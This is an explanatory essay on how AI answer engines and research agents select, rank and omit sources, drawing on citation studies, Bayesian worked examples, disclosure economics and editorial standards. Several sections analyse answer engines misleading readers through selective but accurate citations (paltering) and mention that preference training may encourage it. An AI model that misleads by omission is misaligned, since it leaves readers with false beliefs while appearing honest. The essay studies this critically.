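# How AI systems should choose, rank and omit sources

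## What does an AI search system decide when it picks sources?

A conventional search engine responds to a question with a list of links. An answer engine, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines it, takes a question in ordinary language and returns a written response, attributing the claims in it to a set of web pages. ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of many Google results pages are answer engines. A research agent does more of the work, writing its own searches, reading pages over many steps and producing a cited report. Both kinds of system are built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it, and also include a good deal of other software.

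On most questions, the web holds far more pages than an AI search system will show. Source selection is how the system decides which documents to find, rank, cite or omit for a reader. If someone asks an answer engine whether magnesium supplements help with sleep, for example, the engine picks its sources from a candidate pool, which is all the documents it could have used for that question.

### Writing the searches

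The system may not search at all. OpenAI tells developers that its models may or may not search the web, depending on the prompt. A model that doesn't search answers from what it learned in training. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models in March and April 2025 and found no recorded page visit for 15.6% of them.

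If the system does search, the language model writes the queries, and they are rarely the user's words. Google calls its version "query fan-out". In its example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" at the same time. Queries can also draw on personal details. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the model may use a rough location and saved memories, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks about nearby restaurants gets a search for vegan ones. ChatGPT could likewise run different searches about magnesium for someone who once told it they like herbal remedies than for someone who had not.

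In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed ChatGPT's searches by reading the data that its server streams to the browser. They covered four model settings between March and July 2026, and ran 80 questions 20 times each on the two they studied most closely. In the three newer settings, no observed run searched for the user's exact question. When the question was in Chinese, about 70% of runs on the newest setting searched only in English. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) ran 651 questions about American home internet on a small model through OpenAI's programming interface. The model wrote about four keyword-style queries per question, kept 43% of the question's words and added the current year to nearly a quarter of its queries. Two runs on the same day shared under 3% of their queries.

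When an AI search system writes its queries, it leaves out evidence it doesn't search for. Searching for "magnesium sleep benefits" leads to quite different reading from searching for "magnesium insomnia placebo-controlled trial". Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, call the writing of searches the model's "first editorial decision", and their data support this description. When asked the same question about each 2026 US Senate race, Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, while GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions and hardly ever for polls. Developers can usually obtain the queries, but people reading the finished answer see little sign of them.

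### Fetching and ranking

The queries then go to a retriever, the search software that fetches candidate documents. It can return only what is in its index, a stored and searchable record of part of the web. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's index and eligible for a snippet (the short extract under a search result), and its site must be included in those features. To be eligible for ChatGPT's search, a site must let OpenAI's crawler in. The index may also belong to another company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that searches from business and university accounts may go to Microsoft's Bing. If a journal blocks the relevant crawler, the language model may never receive its magnesium trial.

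Developers who build products on these tools can narrow the sources further. OpenAI lets them limit a search to up to 100 web domains or block up to 100. Its sample code for a question about a diabetes drug allows five medical and government sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That filter may well be sensible for a medical question, but the person asking may not know it exists.

Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the newest setting they studied, fetched about 23 main pages per run on average. The selection depended partly on chance. Twenty runs of the same question turned up 132 different pages in total, and almost 45% of those appeared in only one run.

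A reranker then puts the fetched documents in order before the system writes its answer, and this order strongly affects which ones get cited. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT pooled the results of its several queries into one re-ranked list and cited mostly from the top. It cited 43.8% of the pages in first place, 12.2% of those in places six to ten, and 3.5% of those in places eleven to twenty. The order followed similarity of meaning more than shared words, but neither explained much of it, and the rest depended on signals that Chen and Koudas could not observe. Readers can't reconstruct the list by searching Google either, because 97% of the pages ChatGPT fetched were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. These percentages come from searches about home internet, which is a long way from medicine, so they may not carry over to the magnesium question, though I would be more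 surprised if the steep drop from the top of the list did not carry over.

The drop also appeared in the second market studied, business software, where ChatGPT cited 57.1% of pages ranked first and 8.3% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

### Reading, citing and arranging

The language model takes over again once it receives text, but that text may be only part of each page. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a search operation that returns a title, an address and a snippet for each result, with a separate operation for fetching pages. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, can open a page and search within it, but developers' settings limit how much text comes back. The extract seems to affect which sources are cited. Jiang and colleagues found that 16.9% of the snippets GPT-5.5 Instant cited had 500 characters or more, against 1.9% of the uncited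 ones, although they warn that length may only reflect the type of source or its rank. If a magnesium study has a positive abstract and its caveats are on page nine, the model might receive only the abstract.

Then the model picks what to cite. Jiang and colleagues counted 6.5 of the roughly 23 pages per run as cited, including pages attached to a reference but not displayed separately. Chen and Koudas's smaller model consulted 26 pages and cited 3.

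Strauss and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure this gap, using answers from LMArena, a site where people put one question to two models and compare the results. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of 10 pages and cited 5, while Google's Gemini models visited 4 and cited none. Strauss and colleagues treat the difference as content that the system used without giving credit, which rests on the big assumption that every page in the log was relevant and contributed something. A model may leave a page out because it repeats a better one or was off topic, and the log doesn't show whether an uncited page was left out for such a reason or shaped the answer.

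The stronger evidence comes from comparing models on identical questions. For each extra page visited, some models added 0.45 citations and others 0.19, and versions from the same company differed more than the companies did. So how a company sets up its product affects how many pages get credit, regardless of what the pages contain.

The logs are also incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to cite nearly everything it visited, yet 7% of its citations pointed to pages missing from its log, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had removed some entries. OpenAI now offers developers a complete list of the pages consulted, which it says is often longer than the list of citations. Ordinary ChatGPT users get a Sources button, where available, that shows the cited pages and "other relevant links". Gemini has also changed, and the version that Chen and Koudas tested in 2026 linked to about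 ten pages per answer.

A citation also doesn't always show where a sentence came from. Google says in *AI features and your website* that its models identify more supporting pages while the response is being generated. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, Chen and Koudas found no cited page that named the brand.

The system's last decisions are how to order the sources and how much space to give each. Chen and Koudas showed models the same eight sources in different orders, and ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer Bubbles* that summaries drew heavily on Wikipedia and made much less use of the social media pages they cited. An answer can therefore link to two magnesium studies in the same way but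 give one a paragraph and the other half a clause. Readers can see how much space each study gets, but they have nothing to compare it with.

### How a research agent repeats the loop

A research agent goes through these steps several times, and what it reads in one round shapes its searches in the next. In an example from OpenAI's help page, a researcher asks ChatGPT about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT searches for those drugs, and after reviewing the results it may search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", a term that appears nowhere in the question.

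Jiang and colleagues recorded a short form of this loop in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which averaged about 12 queries over three rounds. It fetched about 74 main pages per run and cited about 8. It fetched three times as many pages as GPT-5.5 Instant and made one or two more citations, though the two settings answered different sets of questions. Its queries became narrower after the first round. The share restricted to a named website rose from 25% to 55%, and the share containing an exact phrase in quotation marks rose from 1% to 23%.

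A good researcher narrows the search after finding a lead, but this gives the first round a lot of influence. If the first magnesium search brings up a manufacturer's page about one favourable trial, the next searches may look for more on that trial, and the agent could read many more pages without finding a sceptical review. The finished report looks thorough whether or not the extra rounds improve the selection of sources. Jiang and colleagues say their data do not show whether extra rounds improve it.

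### Who makes the last choice

A page of ten links is also a selection, because ranking software has already discarded almost the whole web in a way the reader cannot see. But the reader still looks over the titles, extracts and publishers' names and decides what to open. Huang and colleagues counted nine or ten ordinary Google results per query, against a median of three citations from a GPT model with search. The model has also already read and summarized the sources for the reader. Google's users cannot turn off its AI summaries, but they can apply a "Web" filter that shows only links, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

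Few readers of a summary open its sources to judge for themselves, though they can. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) covers 68,879 Google searches made by 900 American adults in March 2025. An AI summary appeared in 18% of those searches, and people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary was present and 15% when it was not, and they ended their browsing session 26% of the time with a summary and 16% without.

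Google objected that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The objection somewhat weakens the comparison of 8% with 15%, because longer searches and questions produce summaries more often, and people who type them might click less anyway. Pew also reran the searches in April to collect the summaries, and matched clicks only to the first three links in each. Still, the 1% figure would have to be far too low for most readers to be checking sources. It is less certain that the figure still holds, because Google has since changed the layout. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*, reported in October that links within the text were moving up.

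### True statements and fair selections

If readers seldom open the sources, they depend on the system to choose them well. This is a question of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it intend. Much of that work concerns honesty, which takes two forms here. Honest generation means asserting only what the system has reason to believe is true, with appropriate confidence. Honest curation means choosing sources that together give a fair picture of the available evidence. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* describes how the company chooses pages to link and, as a separate task, how it checks that responses and links are accurate (covered in November by Schwartz, 2026, in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*).

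A system can manage the first kind of honesty and fail at the second. Suppose the candidate pool for the magnesium question holds twenty sound studies. Four found that people slept better, and sixteen found no clear effect. The answer engine cites three of the four and none of the sixteen. It reports the three results correctly, mentions that the samples were small, and links each sentence to a page that supports it. Someone checking the answer line by line would find nothing to correct, but the person who asked would still get the wrong idea of what the research shows. When one person misleads another with statements that are each true, philosophers call it paltering.

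Preference training, the usual way of shaping a model's behaviour, may not catch unfair selection of sources. It trains a model on ratings of its answers, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and say which is better, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. A rater looking at the magnesium answer can judge whether it is clear and whether the links support the sentences, but doesn't see the other seventeen studies. Unless the developer shows them to the rater or checks the selection in some other way, the training can reward fair selection only indirectly, through whatever the model learns from being rewarded for honest statements.

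## How can accurate citations still mislead?

How much an answer like the magnesium one changes a reader's beliefs depends on how the reader thinks the engine chose its sources. A smaller example shows this with numbers.

### Ten studies, three citations

Suppose there are ten studies of a treatment, all of the same size and quality, and four were positive and six negative. If the treatment works, each study has a 0.7 chance of coming out positive, and if it doesn't, each has a 0.3 chance. Before reading anything, the reader gives the treatment an even chance of working.

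Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds that the treatment works by how much likelier the evidence is if it works than if it doesn't. A positive study therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a negative study divides them by 7/3. Four positives and six negatives leave two more divisions than multiplications, so the odds fall from 1 to (3/7)² = 9/49, a probability of about 0.16. Someone who reads all ten studies should think the treatment probably doesn't work.

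Suppose an answer engine cites three of the positive studies and nothing else. A reader who takes them for a random sample of the research multiplies the odds by (7/3)³, about 12.7, and arrives at a probability of 0.93. The studies are real, the citations are accurate and the arithmetic is correct, so the reader's only mistake is treating the three studies as a random sample.

A warier reader knows that the engine picked those three studies because they were positive. The citations then show only that at least three of the ten studies were positive, which is weak evidence because it would happen 99.8% of the time with a treatment that works and 61.7% of the time with one that doesn't. The probability that the treatment works is therefore 0.998/(0.998 + 0.617), or about 0.62. Knowing how the engine chose removes most of the false confidence, but it can't lower the reader's estimate to 0.16,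 because the other seven studies could still be anything from all positive to all negative.

Even to reach 0.62, readers would have to know that ten studies exist and that the engine picked its three by result, and most readers know neither. If the engine had picked its three positive studies from a pool of five, the right figure would be 0.84, and from a pool of twenty it would be 0.51. A reader who thinks the engine was equally likely to have picked at random or by result would arrive at 0.68.

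Real studies differ in size and quality, and treatments often work only a little. These details would change the figures, but a reader who mistook hand-picked positive results for a random sample would still be too optimistic.

### When suspicion brings everything out

Economists have worked out when a reader can do better than 0.62. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. The buyer buys more if the product seems better, and the salesman earns more commission the more he sells. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

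The example of the ten studies shows why. Suppose the source has room for all ten, the reader knows this, and the source wants the reader to believe in the treatment. If the source shows only three positive studies, a suspicious reader concludes that the other seven were negative and lowers the probability that the treatment works to 0.03. Showing the fourth positive study raises it to 0.16. Hiding the six negative studies gains the source nothing, because the reader already assumes that any missing study is negative. Economists call this process unravelling.

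Milgrom's proof is more general. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he does instead must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as full disclosure would. But a rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy can't be too optimistic on average. Since the buyer is never too pessimistic, being too optimistic in any one case would raise the average too high, so the buyer must end up believing what the full data would have shown.

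This result requires a buyer who can check each piece of data, can check the claim "I have reported everything I know", and understands what the salesman wants. Milgrom then considered a buyer who can take in only some of the observations. There is then an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones that fit, and the buyer infers only that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The reader at 0.62, who sees three studies out of ten, is in this position. So a limit on space is enough to prevent full disclosure, however suspicious the reader is.

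Competition between sources does not always bring out everything relevant, contrary to the conventional view, even when each source supplies verifiable information. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that a sophisticated decision maker who is well informed about the subject and the parties' preferences may not need competition at all. For a decision maker without these advantages, competition is not generally enough, although it helps more if the parties' interests are sharply opposed, as in a courtroom. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) showed that where disclosing verifiable information is costly, each source may disclose less because others are disclosing, and an extra source can leave the decision maker worse off.

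### Why suspicion does less against an answer engine

People who use an answer engine can usually follow a link and check whether the cited study supports the sentence. This meets the condition that the source can't misreport its data, but the other conditions are mostly unmet.

Readers see only the sources an answer cites, so they can't tell when a relevant one is missing. They also don't know which way the selection might be biased, so they can't correct for it. A car buyer knows that the salesman wants a sale, but an answer engine has no obvious financial interest in recommending magnesium. It might favour positive studies on one question and negative studies on the next, depending on how a search is worded or what the index contains.

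Unravelling also depends on the source losing something by staying silent. The salesman reveals his fourth positive study because the buyer's suspicion would otherwise cost him money. A reranker that puts a sceptical review in fourteenth place won't move it up when one reader becomes suspicious, and a retriever can't return a trial that is missing from its index. Companies may respond to distrust if enough customers notice a problem, but omissions are hard to notice. This looks like the most fundamental difference between the theory and answer engines, since more careful reading would not remove it.

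Many readers are not very careful either. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and used the average of a selected sample as their estimate for the whole population. The reader at 0.93 reasons the same way. These studies used stylized games rather than answers about medicine, but the point about feedback probably carries over, because someone who gets a one-sided answer about a supplement may never find out that it was one-sided.

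### Real results, selectively shared

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models what happens when people keep receiving a biased selection of real results. Its historical example is the American tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favourable research and questioned the rest. The industry also supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings were sound, but they helped cigarette companies by drawing attention to another cause of the disease.

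In the model, simulated scientists compare two actions, such as two medical treatments. Action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times, share the results with their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A group of policymakers starts out sceptical of B, runs no experiments, and learns from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only those in which B happened to do badly. Nobody fabricates anything, and the propagandist has no influence over the scientists.

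Under many of the model's settings, the scientists became nearly certain that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was. The propagandist relies on studies that favor A by chance. The model's formula implies that if B succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will make B look worse than A. That share falls to about 13% with a hundred trials per study and to under 0.1% with a thousand. Selective sharing therefore works best when effects are slight and studies are small. Weatherall and colleagues single out biomedical research, since human bodies vary so much that studies often conflict.

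If each policymaker listens to a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists to the network often makes the policymakers' beliefs worse, because the extra studies include more results that are misleading by chance, which a propagandist can pass on. Policymakers do better when they listen to a larger share of the scientists. An answer engine that always cites three pages has a similar problem, because as the literature grows, it becomes easier to find three studies on either side of a question.

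The comparison has limits. The simulated policymakers take every result at face value, including those from the propagandist, so they repeat the error of the reader at 0.93 in every round. The model shows that such readers can reach false certainty from true results, but it doesn't measure how many real readers are like them. In the basic version, a policymaker can also count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist, especially against policymakers with many scientific contacts, but the overall pattern remained. On the other hand, the policymakers hear from some scientists directly, unlike a person who relies on an answer engine for everything they know about a treatment.

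Weatherall and colleagues also gave the propagandist a research budget. It could run its own honest experiments and publish only the ones that favoured A. The best strategy was to split the budget into the smallest possible studies, because one large study would probably favour B and leave nothing to publish. But in a large scientific community working on a hard problem, this was often less effective than passing on other people's results, and it cost more.

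Accurate reports can mislead even when the person choosing them is trying to be fair. In another version, the policymakers got all their information from a journalist who shared one result for each side in every round. Their beliefs still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists' did, but often much more slowly than when the journalist shared two results at random or shared everything. The balanced reporting never improved matters under any setting. Equal space differs from due weight, which represents each view in proportion to its support in reliable sources. An answer engine with no agenda is probably more like this journalist than like the tobacco industry, but a habit of showing both sides is enough to distort what its readers believe.

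### Lying, paltering and omission

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguished three ways of misleading someone. Lying is actively using false statements. Omission is passively failing to disclose relevant information, such as by not correcting someone's mistaken belief. Paltering is actively misleading someone using only true statements.

Suppose a seller's used car twice failed to start in the past year, and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Answering "This car has never had problems" is a lie. Answering that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather is a palter, a true statement used to mislead. If the buyer instead remarks that the car must have had no problems and then changes the subject, a seller who keeps quiet misleads by omission.

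An answer engine that responds to "does this treatment work?" by citing three positive studies and omitting seven others suggests that the research is favourable. This makes the answer closer to a palter, a true statement that creates a false impression, than to a simple omission. When applied to people, the word also implies an intention to mislead, and it is often unclear whether a language model has intentions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by defining deception by its effects, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. The reader at 0.93 is equally wrong whether the selection came from a motive, a habit picked up in training or a bad search query.

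People find paltering more acceptable than lying. In an online experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling the unreliable car, with a one-dollar bonus for a sale. Some had to choose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a palter. The truth had a 30% chance of a sale, the palter 60% and the lie 80%. Of the people offered the palter, 71% chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie, even though the lie was more likely to earn the bonus. Participants also rated the palter as considerably more ethical.

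Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was about as effective as lying in a face-to-face experiment with 80 students. Each student played a landowner negotiating with a trained actor who secretly planned to develop the land commercially, which made it more valuable. When the actor told the truth about the plan, 92% of sellers afterwards believed that the land was for commercial use, compared with 3% when the actor lied and 8% when the actor paltered with lines such as "We have only ever developed residential property before". On average, sellers would accept $53.6 million after hearing the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

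Sellers trusted the three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth, then rated palterers and liars as similarly dishonest. The sellers already knew that the buyer's firm built housing, which probably made the palter easier to believe, and a property negotiation is quite different from a summary of medical research. Another of the experiments seems more relevant to answer engines, which mostly respond to direct questions. In it, people judged a palter more harshly when it was a reply to a direct question.

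Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21% said they lied. This survey deserves more caution than the experiments. Co-author Francesca Gino later faced allegations of data falsification in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors state that she took part in data collection for the executive survey and for none of the other studies, while the fourth did not know.

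### What a ban on false statements leaves out

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed standards for the statements of AI systems. They distinguish narrow truthfulness, which requires only that a system avoid stating falsehoods, from broad truthfulness, which includes avoiding lies, avoiding true statements that mislead, being clear and informative, and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. They want AI systems to be broadly truthful but base their standards on the narrow kind, because they consider the broad kind so vague that developers would not know what to aim for and outside bodies would struggle to recognize violations. Their main proposal is therefore a standard against negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false.

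That standard disregards how a listener reacts and almost never obliges a system to volunteer information. The answer with three positive citations passes it. The same answer also passes their definition of honesty, which in plain notation is:

for every statement S: if the system states S, then the system believes S

The condition applies only to what a system states, so omissions cannot violate it. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that never states anything satisfies it trivially. They want developers to raise both the probability that what a system states is true and the probability that it would state any given truth if asked.

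*Truthful AI* also proposes questioning as a remedy for misleading truths. In "truthfulness amplification", a user asks a follow-up question such as "Would a trusted third-party judge your statement to be misleading?" A truthful system that has used true statements to mislead must then admit it or decline to answer, and a refusal is informative too. In the example of the ten studies, the user could ask whether other research contradicts them.

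This follow-up question would probably catch some bad selections, and asking it takes little effort. But the user has to suspect something first, and the question works better for evidence the system read but didn't cite than for evidence it never found. If the search never returned the six negative studies, the system could truthfully respond that it had found no research against the treatment.

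False statements are much easier to test for than omissions or misleading true statements, so there is a practical case for starting with them. A test for omission has to specify what the model should have said, and a test for misleading true statements has to establish what a reader would infer. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that bear on deception by language models. All 50 tested for fabricated content, but only 18% tested for omission. Three touched on misleading people with technically true statements, which Shi and colleagues call pragmatic distortion, and none made it the main subject. This neglect matters more if preference training makes such statements more common, as some evidence suggests.

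### All selection omits something

A critic could object that even a good textbook, like a list of three citations, leaves out nearly everything written on its subject. If omission misleads, then every answer misleads, and this argument gives no reason to choose one answer over another.

An omission is a fault when the missing material would change the reader's conclusion. Under Milgrom's definition of full disclosure, a salesman discloses fully if the buyer makes the same purchase they would have made after seeing all the data, however much of it he leaves out. In the ten-study example, the omission raises the reader's estimate from 0.16 to 0.93. One sentence stating that four of ten similar studies found a benefit, with a link to one review, would correct this without ten citations.

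The amount an answer leaves out is a poor guide to how misleading it is. Weatherall and colleagues describe a class of heart drugs that looked highly successful in studies measuring irregular heartbeats. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs substantially increased the risk of dying. An answer about these drugs could leave out twenty more heartbeat studies without doing any harm, but leaving out the evidence on deaths could be disastrous.

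Selection can also serve the reader. For example, a vegan looking for dinner loses nothing when an answer engine leaves out steakhouses. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) modelled firms and political campaigns that use what they know about each person to choose what to disclose, and found that both sides can benefit.

The test can be difficult to apply because its result depends on the reader and on the quality of the missing studies. A study of side effects in pregnancy, for example, would change only some readers' decisions. And if all six negative studies had used a dose too small to do anything, a reader who knew that would ignore them, so the answer could fairly leave them out. Whoever applies the test therefore has to consider what a reader would conclude after learning both what the missing studies found and how good they were. This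 requires access to the candidate pool, so the company or an outside auditor usually has to do it rather than the reader.

"Conclusion" also has to cover more than a yes or no. If the engine cites only two of the negative studies, a reader who takes them for a random sample will divide the odds by 7/3 twice and get 0.16, the correct probability. But this reader will also think the research was unanimous, when four of the ten studies found a benefit. Someone deciding whether to fund an eleventh study would want to know about the disagreement, so an answer that hides it should fail the test even if it leads to the correct probability.

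## By what standard should sources be chosen?

Comparing the magnesium answer with its full candidate pool can show that the answer leaves out too much, but not which three studies the engine should have cited instead. Search engineers, encyclopedia editors and broadcasters have all had to choose from more material than they could show, and their rules often conflict.

### Relevance, reliability and independence

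Search engines start from relevance. Stephen Robertson's *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (1977) sets out the idea that a search system serves its users best by listing documents in order of how likely each is to be useful to the person asking. Any workable standard has to include some version of this, since an excellent page about zinc doesn't help someone asking about magnesium.

Robertson also gave a counterexample, which he credited to William Cooper. Suppose two thirds of the people who type a query would be happy with any one of nine documents, and the other third only with a tenth document. The nine all outrank the tenth, so an engine that cites three documents never helps that third, although replacing one of the three with the tenth would satisfy everybody.

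Choosing sources by relevance also doesn't exclude pages that are on topic but wrong. In May 2024, one of Google's AI Overviews advised eating a small rock every day. Liz Reid, who ran Google's search business, explained in *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024) that hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat. The system had linked to one of the few sites that covered the question, and that site had republished a satirical article.

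The usual remedy is to rate publishers. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of outlets whose reliability they have debated, and companies such as NewsGuard sell ratings of news sites. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they mostly agreed. The agreement is some evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary, though experts with similar backgrounds could share blind spots.

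The bigger weakness is that ratings apply to whole outlets, while readers rely on particular pages. A respected newspaper may rewrite a press release without checking it, and a careful trial may sit on an obscure university site. Ratings also don't help with choosing the mix of sources, since all three positive magnesium studies could have come from good journals.

Independence matters because several sources may rest on the same evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement should not make a layperson more confident if the second expert would have agreed with the first whether or not the first was right. In the example of the ten studies, one positive study raises the reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose an engine cites that study, the university's press release and a newspaper story about it. All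 three report the same result, but a reader who counts them separately ends up at 0.93 instead of 0.7.

Software can easily spot pages with nearly identical text, but a press release and a newspaper story about the same study may not share a sentence, so someone has to trace both back to the study. Independence also doesn't guarantee quality, since people working separately can each reach a wrong conclusion.

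### Due weight and equal space

An engine could follow all of these rules and still cite three positive studies, as long as they were relevant, well published and independent. Wikipedia's neutrality policy addresses the balance of the whole set. Editors represent every significant viewpoint that appears in reliable sources, in proportion to its prominence in those sources rather than its popularity with the public. An editor should be able to support a majority view with standard reference works, and a significant minority view by naming prominent people who hold it. A view with only a tiny following doesn't belong in a general article, so Wikipedia's article on the Earth doesn't discuss the modern belief that the Earth is flat.

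Journalists and broadcasters have more often defended equal space. American law requires a broadcaster that gives airtime to one candidate to offer rivals the same opportunity, with exceptions for news programmes. Equal space is appealing because a reporter who quotes one person from each side doesn't have to decide who is right and is hard to accuse of favouritism.

Giving opposing views equal attention becomes a problem when the evidence isn't evenly split. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. Climate scientists largely agreed by then that humans contribute.

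Experiments suggest that this kind of coverage changes what readers believe. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different news articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read an article with claims both for and against a link were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that medical experts were divided.

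Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) is more worrying for answer engines. Koehler told every participant exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and also showed some participants comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one, although the comments added nothing to the count. So an engine that cites one study for magnesium and one against may leave readers thinking the research is more evenly divided than it is, even if it adds that four of twenty studies found a benefit. Including the count probably helps, but it can't be relied on to correct the impression created by citing one study on each side.

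The ten-study example supports the same conclusion. One positive and one negative study cancel out, so a reader who takes them for a fair sample stays at 0.5, whereas all ten studies would have led to 0.16. Citing one positive and two negative studies brings the reader to 0.30, which is closer but still too high, because three citations can't reproduce a split of four to six. Citing a good review of all ten would inform the reader better than citing any three of the studies.

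Due weight requires someone to decide first which sources are reliable, so any mistakes in those ratings carry over. It is also unclear what to weigh. An engine that counts papers will rank twenty small studies above one large trial, even when the trial is the better evidence. Answer engines have a few seconds to settle questions like these, which Wikipedia's editors sometimes argue about for years on discussion pages.

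### Fairness to publishers

All of these standards are for the reader's benefit. Publishers have an interest too, because a page that nobody sees earns nothing and persuades no one. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives this interest a mathematical form. A document's exposure is the attention it can expect, which depends on where the system ranks it:

exposure of document d = sum over positions j of (probability that d is in position j) × (attention that position j receives)

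"Fairness of Exposure in Rankings" opens with the example of a site that ranks six job applicants. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men on top. If attention at position j is proportional to 1/log₂(1 + j), a common assumption, the women get 45% less exposure on average than the men, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower.

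Singh and Joachims don't insist on one definition of fairness. Under one of their options, two groups get equal exposure on average. Under another, exposure is proportional to merit, so that

exposure of group A / usefulness of group A = exposure of group B / usefulness of group B

A single fixed ranking usually can't satisfy this constraint, because someone has to come first. The method therefore calculates a set of probabilities and uses them to draw a random ranking for each user, keeping the lists as useful as the constraint allows.

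The argument for giving sources exposure in proportion to their merit is stronger for an answer engine than for a page of links, because a publisher in eleventh place on a list still gets a little attention, while an uncited one gets none. If ten studies are equally sound and relevant and the engine has room for three, then by this standard it should cite each in 30% of answers.

That would be fair to the ten research teams, but less so to each reader. With four positive studies and six negative ones, a random choice of three would show one reader in thirty only positive studies. A third of readers would see a positive majority. The errors average out across thousands of readers, but each person deciding whether to take the treatment sees only one selection. Fair exposure makes most sense when choosing between pages that contain the same information, such as five newspapers' reports of one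 court ruling.

### Letting readers choose

Readers could also decide for themselves whom to trust. Since 2025 Google has let people mark preferred news outlets, which then appear more often among its top stories. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes ChatGPT as objective by default with strong user controls, so that people can "make up their own minds". One argument for this approach is that it limits the power of a few companies. If they choose the sources for a billion people, a mistake or bias in one company's ratings reaches nearly everyone. Readers who choose for themselves will also make mistakes, but they will make different ones.

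Readers as a group can also judge news sources well. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When Democrats and Republicans were weighted equally, their average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

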